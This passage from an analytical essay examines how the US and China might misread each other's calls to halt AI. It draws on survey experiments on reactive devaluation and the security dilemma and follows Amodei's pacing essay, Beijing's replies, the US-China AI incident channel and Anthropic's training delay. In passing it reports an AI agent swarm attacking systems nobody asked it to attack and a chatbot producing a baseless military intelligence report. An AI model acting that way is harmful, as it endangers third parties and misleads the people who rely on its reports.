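A sender may also overestimate how convincing a sacrifice has been. The University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai Quek* summarises three experiments from 2016 in which players could pay to show that they were determined. Determined players were more likely to pay, but their opponents gave way less often than the payers expected. Those experiments concerned threats, not reassurance. If the same gap exists for restraint, a government that has shut down its best AI model to prove its sincerity will probably expect more trust than it gets, and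 may see its rival's continued distrust as a sign of bad faith.

### How the two publics judge each other's acts

The students at Purdue played against anonymous partners. In 2024 the political scientists Kertzer, Brutger and Quek published parallel survey experiments on Americans and Chinese, who have real opinions about each other. The researchers looked for what they call security dilemma thinking, in which people see a military step, such as a naval deployment, as defensive when their own country takes it and as offensive when the rival does. They found evidence of it in both publics, and more among the Chinese.

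Oskamp found a similar double standard among American students in the 1960s, but his surveys covered only one of the two superpowers. Surveying both publics provides a check on each one's answers. If Americans call an American patrol defensive and the Chinese call the same patrol offensive, at least one public is wrong, unless the patrol has both purposes, but the survey cannot establish which. If each public is right about its own country, each is wrong about the other, and the spiral model applies.

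Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried to reduce this kind of thinking. They surveyed both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and prompted people to consider one of four things that scholars expect to calm such fears:

- Weapons for defence can sometimes be told apart from weapons for attack.
- The two economies depend on each other.
- Both countries have nuclear weapons.
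- Each country's acts can frighten the other in the same way.

None of the prompts easily reduced the perceived threat. Bell and Quek take this as support for scholars who think the security dilemma is hard to escape. However, a reminder in a survey is a weak treatment, because people already know that China and the United States trade with each other and have nuclear weapons. The result is good evidence that reassuring arguments do not work well on the public, but much weaker evidence about inspections or destroyed weapons, which would give people new facts.

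The greater suspicion on the Chinese side is consistent with *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a review for the US Army War College. It concludes that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, although American opinion may also be growing more negative. An American call for a halt might therefore meet more distrust in China than a Chinese call would in the United States, at least among the public.

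### Why taking the other side's view can backfire

Herz thought leaders could soften the security dilemma if they understood how they looked to a rival. Politicians often give similar advice. President Joe Biden reportedly considered "strategic empathy" an essential part of his foreign policy, according to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, a paper in The Journal of Politics.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested the idea by asking some of their respondents to take the other country's perspective. This changed respondents' policy preferences, but often towards escalation. They argue that the exercise can backfire when people feel that the rival threatens their identity or goals. For example, an American who already believes that China wants to drive the United States out of Asia might, when asked to see a Chinese naval patrol from China's point of view, imagine officials planning to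 do that and feel more threatened. Someone with a milder view of China might imagine officials worried about their trade routes and feel less threatened.

Taking a harder line after such an exercise is sometimes reasonable. In the laboratory game, a benign player needed to know whether the partner would cooperate, and a frightened partner often would not, even if that partner was also benign. An American who realises for the first time how threatened China feels may correctly conclude that China is less aggressive than he thought and also more likely to arm. If he then wants more American ships, he has become more hawkish because he understands China better.

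*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), an early draft that reuses survey data from both countries, reaches the opposite conclusion, that perspective taking reduces the wish to escalate. Both findings can be true if the exercise slightly calms most people and greatly alarms some, but the draft is too weak a source to settle the question.

Casler and Groves asked Americans to take the perspective of India's or China's leader before judging a treaty that would require the United States to cut carbon emissions or stop making tactical nuclear weapons. Landau-Wells (2024) reports in *Effort versus accuracy* that the exercise made people more cooperative, but only those with certain party leanings. Such a treaty is closer to a restraint proposal than a naval patrol is, and the result gives some reason to think that perspective taking is less likely to backfire when the subject is an agreement.

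#### Trying is not the same as succeeding

Landau-Wells tested whether people who try to see a threat as someone else sees it do so accurately, a question the other studies left open. About half of the 839 Americans in the main experiment explained why they themselves considered climate change or illegal immigration dangerous by rating nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. The others guessed how people who were worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people had plausibly given.

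On average, the guessers did better than chance, but only because of those who thought the issue was as dangerous as the worried people did. Guessers who saw little danger were accurate less often than random answers would have been. Their wrong guesses were still closer to the truth than random ones, so they had tried but misunderstood what worried people fear. Party and ideology did not explain the difference, and thinking first about the other people's emotions did not help.

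The guessers were judging fellow Americans, with whom they had no quarrel over territory or weapons. Two rival governments would find the task harder. If the result applies to governments, an official who does not believe that advanced AI is dangerous will probably misjudge why a rival is calling for a halt, even if he tries hard and in good faith to understand. He may conclude that the rival wants a commercial or military advantage because he cannot imagine being afraid of AI.

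Abbe recommends that officials look for information about the rival's view and test their assumptions against it, instead of relying on imagination. When someone calls for a halt, officials could ask them what they saw in the training run and what they expect to happen next.

### Groups, haste and power

Governments usually make such judgements in groups. Kertzer and colleagues had already found that group discussion does not reduce reactive devaluation. Diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

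A later experiment by Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes (2025) suggests that groups may respond even less to signals than individuals do. Participants judged an adversary's resolve, or determination to stand firm, and then received new information. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less. A committee's first impressions may therefore matter more to it than what the adversary does afterwards.

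In the previous section's example, Gorbachev's tank cuts were nine times as likely from a security-seeking state as from an expansionist one, and they raised the American official's trust from 0.4 to 0.86. A committee that started at 0.4 but treated the cuts as only three times as likely would barely reach the two-thirds trust it needed to hold back.

If the committee had started with slightly less trust, it would have kept arming after a signal that should have persuaded it. The figures are invented, and the experiment measured resolve, not hostility. A group's firm first opinion could also be justified if its members had pooled real knowledge to reach it.

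Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub (2024) examined records of 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 decision-makers was. Presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated a discussion, even after allowing for the president's own views. These were real decisions, but presidents may have invited more hawks when they were already leaning towards a hard line.

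Haste may have the same effect. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that standing firm, in line with the deterrence model, is the intuitive response to a rival, while careful thought tends to lead people towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment with time pressure and an analysis of texts by American foreign policy officials during the Cold War. An emergency call for a halt leaves little time for such thought. A caller who can give the other side a few days to study the evidence without increasing the danger may get a better hearing than one who demands an answer within hours.

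In separate work from 2024, Caleb Pomeroy found that a sense of power increases the threat people perceive. This suggests that a country ahead in AI could be more suspicious of a rival's warning than the country behind, even though one might expect its lead to make it feel safe enough to consider the warning fairly.

### Backing down in front of an audience

A leader who privately believes a rival's warning still has to defend the decision to stop. Quek and several colleagues have studied how leaders do this in China and in disputes involving it.

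In a 2015 survey experiment, Quek and Johnston tested five ways a Chinese leader might justify concessions in a territorial dispute. Four raised approval above the level for a concession with no such justification: promising economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, citing the harm conflict would do to its development, and accepting mediation by the United Nations. The fifth, backing down in the face of American military threats, lowered approval, especially among nationalists and hawks. A threat attached to a call for a halt might likewise make it harder for Beijing to agree, even if Chinese leaders believed the threat.

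During the trade war, Koo and Quek (2024) looked for ways to let both sides back down. They tested descriptions a government could use to present de-escalation to its own people as a win. The University of Hong Kong reports that some made Chinese respondents feel that China had won and reduced the political damage to their government. But the effect weakened when the United States used the same descriptions. An American claim of victory could undercut Beijing's effort to calm the conflict, even when the United States was the side backing down.

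The damage here comes from what the first government tells its own voters. An American president who persuaded China to pause its largest training runs would be tempted to announce that China had given in. If the finding applies to AI, that announcement could help end the pause.

An experiment in Japan found a similar split between audiences. Kohama, Quek and Tago tested ways for a leader to back down in the real dispute between China and Japan. Strategies that reduced the damage at home generally did not improve the leader's reputation in the rival country.

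#### Who makes the first move

Quek and Yeung (2026), in *Deescalating a Trade War*, came closest to testing whether it matters which side proposes restraint. In the spring of 2023 they asked 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese to imagine a trade war in 2025. One country called on the other to work together to end it and announced that it would start by removing tariffs on $100 billion of goods. The other country then removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods, or did nothing. Quek and Yeung randomly varied which country went first.

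The opening move resembled a step in Osgood's plan, since the first country acted without waiting for a promise. When the rival went first, between 67% and 72% of Americans and between 77% and 84% of Chinese approved of their own government returning the concession, depending on how much it gave. Americans disliked their own government's failure to return a Chinese concession more than China's failure to return an American one, even though the first outcome left the United States $100 billion ahead.

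People were less forgiving when their own country had been generous. Approval fell sharply in both countries when the other side gave back only half as much as it had received.

These results are evidence against the idea that Americans and Chinese reject every initiative from the other side. They are not a clean test of reactive devaluation, because no one judged the same tariff cut from a friendly country. In an earlier survey that did make this comparison, described by Quek and Yeung, Americans, Australians and Germans were less willing to reciprocate a tariff cut from an adversary such as China or Russia than one from an ally.

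*How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade cooperation* (Schweinberger, 2022) surveyed 4,181 people in the two countries. Support for cooperation fell more when people heard that a trading partner had broken its promises than it rose when they heard that the partner had kept them. This was mostly true regardless of which country the partner was. Accusations about human rights and military affairs also reduced support for trade, so a call for an AI halt could lose support because of an unrelated dispute.

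Mutual restraint is easier with tariffs than with AI training. Anyone can see whether a government has removed a tariff, and the government can restore it within weeks if the other side cheats. A halt in AI training would be harder to observe, and a side that cheated might gain a lead that the other could not close. Willingness to match a tariff cut is therefore weak evidence of willingness to stop training.

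### How far citizens speak for leaders

Most of these findings come from studies of students or the general public. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of results in which researchers gave the same experimental treatment to political elites and to ordinary people. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. He also studied 12 rounds of foreign policy surveys over 43 years, in which elites and the public did hold different opinions. Much of that gap came from basic differences in the groups' makeup rather than from expertise.

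In *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, Powers and Strange (2023) presented scenarios about an undemocratic country that was growing stronger to staff at American foreign policy think tanks and to members of the public. They varied what the country said about the international order and how it behaved in foreign aid and investment. Cooperative behaviour generally reduced the perceived threat more than cooperative statements did, though statements reduced it further when the behaviour matched them. The experts and the public reacted in much the same way.

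Think-tank staff often move into government, but they don't decide anything while they are at a think tank. Researchers have only occasionally managed to test people who hold office:

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Signals that carry a cost change judgements of an adversary's resolve | Members of the Israeli parliament and the public |
| Hawkish advisers make confrontation more likely | Records of American presidents and their advisers |
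| Quick judgement favours standing firm | Survey and laboratory participants, with supporting texts by American officials |
| Reassuring behaviour works better than words | American think-tank staff and the public |
| Benign players often fail to trust each other | American students |
| People excuse their own country's military acts | American and Chinese publics |
| American claims of victory make it harder for Beijing to back down | Chinese public |

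In the Israeli study, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), members of parliament differed a good deal in how credible they found the same signal. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences, but their military or political experience did not. Yoder and Haynes similarly found that some students were much harder to reassure than others in the same position.

None of the studies in the table tested Chinese officials, whose reading of an American call for a halt would matter more than the Chinese public's. Elites and the public reason similarly in other countries, so it is reasonable to expect the same in China, but officials may still reach different conclusions. In an experiment both groups read the same short text, while in a real crisis officials also have intelligence reports and technical advisers, which can correct or strengthen a suspicion.

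Surveys of the public are more direct evidence of the pressure leaders face, but leaders may misjudge that pressure. Kertzer and four colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites overestimated how inward-looking the public was and underestimated how much people respond to the position of international organisations. An American president might therefore reject a mutual halt because of a mistaken fear of public backlash.

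### No test yet on AI agreements

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied who proposes an agreement on AI. The tariff study is the nearest equivalent for the two countries, but it doesn't include a warning, so it can't show whether people who distrust the proposer also dismiss the danger.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Americans and Chinese could read the same short call for a halt, attributed to their own government, the rival government or a neutral group of scientists, and then rate separately how likely the danger is and how fair the terms are. Another version could add that the caller had already shut down its own best model. Few governments would do that over a danger they had invented, so if the rival's name still lowered belief in the danger, that would be much stronger evidence of bias than a lower rating for the terms.

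## Beijing's answers to American AI proposals in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Chinese officials had to answer two American proposals about AI, which are a better guide than tariff surveys to how they treat such proposals. On the 12th Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down and for tighter limits on chip sales to China. A Chinese state newspaper called the essay a Cold War playbook. On the 20th Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, suggested to Chinese officials that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents, and within a week his idea became part of a summit agreement.

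### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for alarm. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

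Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check that the others were complying. Amodei asked China to hold back only in this last step. He proposed restraint rather than an emergency halt, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

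In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reported that the essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Amodei was open about the purpose, predicting that such measures, if the United States carried them out well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

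### Who answered, and what they were answering

Beijing gave several answers, and news reports sometimes confused them. Stan wrote that China's commerce ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. This is probably a mistake, because Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) carried nearly the same words from the ministry on 9 September, three days before the essay came out. The ministry was then answering American security agencies, which had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, or training their own models on the output of American ones.

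Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay on 14 September. He said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the quoted remarks, he condemned the tone and the rivalry but did not reject a slowdown.

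The Cold War phrase came from Global Times, a state-run newspaper. In an editorial on 13 September, it argued that the essay appeared to be about global safety but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". A commentary with the same theme circulated that day, and Beijing Daily republished it as *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026), or "Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' brings out a Cold War script". The language in Global Times may be close to what officials think, but a state newspaper can be ruder than a ministry preparing for a summit.

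| Who | When | What they were answering | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce ministry | 9 September | American accusations of distillation | The United States wants technological hegemony, but China is willing to discuss AI as an equal |
| Global Times editorial | 13 September | Amodei's essay | It is a Cold War playbook |
| Foreign ministry | 14 September | Amodei's essay | Fearmongering and confrontation serve nobody |
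| Li Chenggang, trade negotiator | After the talks of 20 September | The talks with Bessent | They were "not bad" |
| Chinese government | 26 September | Bessent's idea, after the summit | China agrees to set up a channel |

Chinese researchers also commented in their own words, though Global Times chose whom to quote. In its article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei contradicted himself by accepting that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation while wanting to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic faced growing competition from Chinese models, which are cheaper and which anyone can download, and that Amodei wanted to protect his company's position.

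Liu Shaoshan, who runs a robotics research programme in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said AI companies have an incentive to persuade people that their technology will decide the future of civilisation. A company that succeeds becomes "strategic infrastructure", he said, which raises its valuation and makes it harder for competitors to enter the market. But he also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

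### Did they object to the terms or to the author?

The hostility to the chip measures can be explained without reactive devaluation. Amodei had written that he wanted to slow China down, so Chinese readers did not have to infer his motives from who he was. They would presumably have disliked the same measures if a European professor had proposed them. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

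Anthropic's record gave further grounds for suspicion. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that if the United States and its allies stopped China from evading chip controls and distilling American models, they might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Hu Xijin, a well-known commentator and former editor of Global Times, put China's lag at three to six months in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026). If the two figures measure the same thing, which is uncertain, the plan would put China another 6 to 21 months behind.

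Chinese reactions to the proposed slowdown are a better place to look for bias. If American companies slowed down while Chinese ones carried on, it would help China catch up, so a Chinese reader who cared only about the race should have liked the first two steps of Amodei's plan, just as an American who cared only about safety should have welcomed Soviet missile cuts. But the researchers in Global Times concentrated on the chip limits and on Anthropic's motives. This may be reactive devaluation, but the evidence is weak, because Amodei paired the slowdown with measures that he expected to more than offset it. He wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead.

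President Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The Chinese newspaper Global Times, by contrast, thought that Amodei's plan would hold China back. Maoz and colleagues found something similar when Israeli hawks and Arabs each thought that the same peace proposal favoured the other side. But Trump and Global Times could both have been right, because Trump was objecting to the slowdown and Global Times mostly to the chip limits.

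#### The same author, earlier in the year

Chinese commentators had been kinder to Amodei a few months earlier. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a Chinese commentary that discussed one of his earlier essays sympathetically and called him "gentle and elegant". It did so even though the essay treated the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat and Amodei was already a prominent supporter of chip controls. In April another widely republished commentary highlighted US Senator Bernie Sanders's fears about AI and his proposals for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons.

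Neither commentary is consistent with the idea that Chinese readers automatically reject warnings from Americans, or from Amodei in particular. The comparison is inexact, though, because a technology writer has more freedom to admire an American than an official newspaper does. The September essay also appeared days after the distillation charges and less than two weeks before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, so readers could more easily take it for a sign of American policy.

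In his column, Hu wrote that he believed Amodei sincerely wanted to reduce the danger of AI escaping human control, which Hu described as imminent. He then argued that Amodei also wanted to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI. Up to that point, Hu judged the danger and the terms of the slowdown separately, as an unbiased reader should.

But Hu then wrote that Amodei's mind held dark things that had no place in science, and that China must never relax its guard against such a man. A reader who believes this will probably distrust Amodei's next proposal whatever its terms. Still, Hu's anger was specific to Amodei and his record. He noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had not publicly attacked China's downloadable models.

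People in China could also reject Amodei's plan and still accept that AI was dangerous. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. At the summit later that month, Xi said that AI must remain "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

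### Bessent's quieter proposal

Bessent made his suggestion at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters, where he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and Li Chenggang. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent wanted each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty.

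Beijing did not immediately accept the American proposal. Xinhua's report on the talks described them as candid and constructive and mentioned AI, but left out the proposal. Li's "not bad" referred to the talks as a whole.

Greer said that chip export controls were not part of the discussion. Beijing had long wanted to reopen the subject, and leaving it out kept the existing controls in place. Neither proposal gave China any chips, but Amodei wanted to tighten the controls, while Bessent asked for something that China could grant without first settling the argument over chips.

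#### A near miss at sea

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, suggests that a frightening mistake led to the agreement. In the spring, during the American conflict with Iran, US military analysts used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft were already in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report, saw that it was baseless and had the operation called off.

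CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, two days before the Manhattan talks. Neither government has linked the two events. CNN's story can't have been the reason for the talks, because the commerce ministry had already said on 9 September that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI, and Nikkei had reported that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks. The story may, however, have made a channel for incidents seem more urgent.

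The near miss illustrates what such a channel might do. If American forces had boarded the ship, China would have seen an unprovoked attack and might have retaliated, not knowing that a chatbot had made an error. Acemoglu and Wolitzky warn about mistakes that only one side knows about. A quick message admitting the error could have corrected this one, if China believed it.

#### One agreement in two wordings

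After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September, each government announced the agreement in its own words. The White House said the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would establish a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text contains the same two commitments but calls the subject AI, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

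"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement did not use it. Most researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people. By that definition, a chatbot's mistake about a cargo ship would not be an "SI incident", although it is the kind of accident that a channel could most easily stop from getting worse.

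ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought regular contact between lower-level officials could sustain the improved relations longer than a friendly meeting between leaders would.

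### Why two proposals are not an experiment

It is tempting to conclude that Beijing accepts American proposals on AI as long as they leave out hostile terms. That may be true, but the two proposals differed in much more than their terms:

| | Amodei, 12 September | Bessent, 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Head of a private company | Senior member of the US government |
| Audience | American companies and the US government | A Chinese vice-premier |
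| Setting | Public essay | Closed meeting, with remarks to reporters afterwards |
| What China would have to do | Accept tighter chip limits now and possibly slow down later | Report serious incidents |
| Effect on the American lead | Would widen it, by the author's own account | None intended |

Amodei was asking Washington to do something to China, not really making China an offer, and Chinese officials had to comment in public. Bessent asked a Chinese official for something in private, four days before Xi arrived, when both governments needed results to announce. China also had little to lose from Bessent's idea. Even a government that strongly discounted all American proposals might have agreed to it.

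A few invented probabilities show how little the pair can reveal. Suppose a strongly biased Chinese government would reject Amodei's essay with a probability of 0.95 and accept Bessent's channel with a probability of 0.6. For an unbiased government, let the figures be 0.9 and 0.8. The chance of getting both answers is then 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 with strong bias and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 without it. Someone who started out thinking that strong bias was as likely as not should now put the chance at:

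P(strong bias, given both answers) = (0.5 × 0.57) / (0.5 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 0.72) ≈ 0.44

Six points is not much to learn from two diplomatic episodes. A comparison would be more useful if Bessent suggested Amodei's chip limits in private, or if Amodei published an essay calling for an incident channel without mentioning the American lead.

The acceptance rules out the extreme view that Chinese officials treated every American initiative on AI as a trick, as Dulles tended to treat Soviet gestures. They had an easy excuse to refuse this one, because American agencies had accused Chinese companies of theft less than two weeks before.

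### The channel after two months

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). That goes further than an alert system because it concerns what companies do before anything goes wrong.

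The two sides met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after the United States had tightened its chip curbs. Beijing was therefore willing to keep talking about AI even while Washington was doing part of what Amodei had asked for. This supports the view that Chinese officials can separate a proposal from other American behaviour they resent. They might still reject a deal that included the curbs, as Amodei's package would have. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society had raised this difficulty in September, when she asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

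Xi has called for countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump has refused to accept global rules. Each position suits the country's place in the AI race, since a country that is slightly behind loses little from a shared limit on the pace of development, and a country that is ahead may prefer no limit. American officials therefore have reason to discount Xi's call but, as with the Tsar's call in 1898, they can infer little from it about whether he is sincere.

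#### What counts as an incident?

The published statements leave the most important details of the channel undefined. Berkowitz noted in September that they did not specify which incidents would qualify. By mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

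The threshold for reporting is hard to set. Huxiu cites a British institute that recorded 306 cases of AI systems going out of control in July 2026. If governments had to report every such case, they would exchange about ten messages a day and could miss the one that mattered. If they reported only disasters, they would send nothing when an early warning was most useful. The attack by OpenAI's agents did little economic damage, so a strict threshold would have excluded it, even though Amodei considered it one of the two main reasons to slow down.

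Huxiu reports that the two sides had not agreed on who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, and that China insisted on equal treatment so that the United States could not define the term alone. China has good reason to insist, because if the United States alone decided, it could demand reports on Chinese accidents and classify its own as minor. Each government would then interpret the other's silence as concealment.

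Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. An American official could therefore use it to report that an American system had escaped control. Asking China to stop a training run would fall outside that description, and the published statements do not oblige the recipient to stop anything, or even to reply.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. If they routinely exchanged messages about small incidents, each could check the other's reports against what it later learned from other sources. Officials could then judge a serious warning by that record rather than by who sent it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw room for cooperation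 on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, where small incidents are common.

Salib thinks a deal to slow AI would need more pressure, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get one. Quek and Johnston found that the Chinese public disliked backing down under military threats. If it disliked giving in to a trade threat just as much, the threat could backfire.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

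On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced limits that Anthropic would place on itself. He wrote that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) by at least six weeks, until January. He said the time would go into security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

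The six-week delay is a real commercial risk for Anthropic, because a competitor may release a better model first and investors are watching as the company prepares to go public. If Chinese models are three to six months behind, six weeks is roughly a quarter to a half of that gap.

But that comparison exaggerates what China would gain. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and other American companies have not stopped. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

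The delay is therefore a fairly weak signal of restraint, because a company that only wanted to look responsible before selling its shares could also wait six weeks, especially if it needed the time anyway for engineering work. Anthropic can restart whenever it likes. Outsiders cannot see whether the computers and data were ready in November, so they can't tell how much of the delay is a sacrifice. The evaluators that Anthropic promised to admit could check some of this, but Chinese officials would then have to trust evaluators whom an American company had let in.

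Much of an AI company's security work is meant to stop hackers from stealing its models, and Hu had listed protection against such theft among the measures he thought Amodei was aiming at China. A Chinese reader who agreed with him could also see a delay "for security" as time for American companies to protect their models from China, even though the work on alignment would make everyone safer.

In Washington, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, voiced much the same suspicion of Amodei's motives as Xiao and Liu had. He called the legislation Amodei proposed in November "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

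Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. Like Churchill's naval holiday, such a conditional offer gives the other side little new evidence about the proposer's intentions. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to let foreigners check what is running in Chinese data centres, a question that Bessent's channel allowed both governments to avoid.

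## How far an emergency call to halt AI would be misread

An official in Beijing who receives an emergency call from the United States to halt AI has to judge whether the danger is real and whether the Americans will stop too. If there is no danger, a halt wastes time. If the Americans keep training, a Chinese halt leaves China behind and still exposed to the danger.

Reactive devaluation mainly affects whether the official believes the danger is real, because he may trust a warning less when it comes from a rival. Experiments have measured the effect on the terms of proposals, so extending it to a factual warning is a guess. The security dilemma mainly affects whether he believes the Americans will stop, since he can't easily see what they are doing or why. The two judgements also affect each other. If he thinks the Americans are still training, he will suspect that they don't believe their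 own warning.

A government may reject a call to halt AI even if it accepts that AI is dangerous. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Yet the article also reports that Beijing was issuing its own updated AI risk framework.

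### A rough estimate

In the 1986 survey, changing the disarmament plan's author from neutral analysts to Gorbachev lowered approval from 80% to 44%, which cut the odds of approval by a factor of 5.1. Suppose a rival's name does the same to a warning about AI. If the listener would think a neutral source's warning true with probability *b*, the chance he gives the same warning from a rival is

*b* / (*b* + 5.1 × (1 − *b*))

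A warning that would be 50% believable from a neutral source is then about 16% believable from a rival. One at 80% falls to 44%, and one at 95% falls to 79%.

These figures are only an illustration. The survey measured whether citizens approved of a plan, not whether leaders believed a warning, and shares of people can move much further than any one person's opinion. The percentages themselves come from Ross's summaries and may be off. If Gorbachev's true figure had been 55%, the factor would be 3.3, and if it had been 33%, the factor would be 8.1. The table shows how much the choice of factor matters:

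| Factor by which the rival's name cuts the odds | Neutral source 50% believable | 80% believable | 95% believable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (an unbiased reader, if a rival offers fair terms with probability 0.5 and one-sided terms with probability 0.8) | 38% | 71% | 92% |
| 2.3 (an effect half as large as in 1986, closer to the Israeli results) | 30% | 63% | 89% |
| 5.1 (the 1986 survey) | 16% | 44% | 79% |
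| 10 | 9% | 29% | 66% |

If 1.6 is the reasonable discount, the misreading is the difference between that row and the row for 1986, which is about 22 points for the weakest warning, 27 for the middle one and 13 for the strongest. The misreading is therefore largest for a warning that is plausible but not overwhelming.

If the call leaves an official putting the danger at only 16%, that can still be an improvement. If he put it at 5% before, he is now much more worried, although a call from a neutral scientist would have worried him more.

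### How much belief is enough?

In Kydd's theory, a state with the superpower payoffs used earlier should hold back only if its trust in the other side is at least 0.67. If the listener wants to be that sure of the danger before he stops, only the strongest of the three warnings is enough. The same is true at 0.5, the threshold in Yoder and Haynes' laboratory game. At 0.17, the threshold for a state that loses little if the other side cheats, the middle warning is also enough, and the weakest falls just short.

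However, Kydd's threshold was meant for trust in the rival, not belief in a danger. A better calculation uses both. If the danger is real, let the listener value a shared halt at 4 and training alone at 3. If there is no danger, he would rather train while the caller sits idle, so the values are 3 and 4. Either way, he gets 2 if both train and 0 if he halts alone. Let *d* be the chance that the danger is real and *p* the chance that the caller stops, and suppose for now that neither depends on the other. Halting is then worthwhile when

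*p* ≥ 2 / (1 + 2*d*)

When the danger is certain, this gives 0.67, as before. When *d* is 50%, it gives 1, so a listener who thinks the danger less likely than that should refuse even if he is sure that the caller will stop. An official who puts the danger at 44% therefore needs evidence about the danger, and inspections of American data centres would not change his answer.

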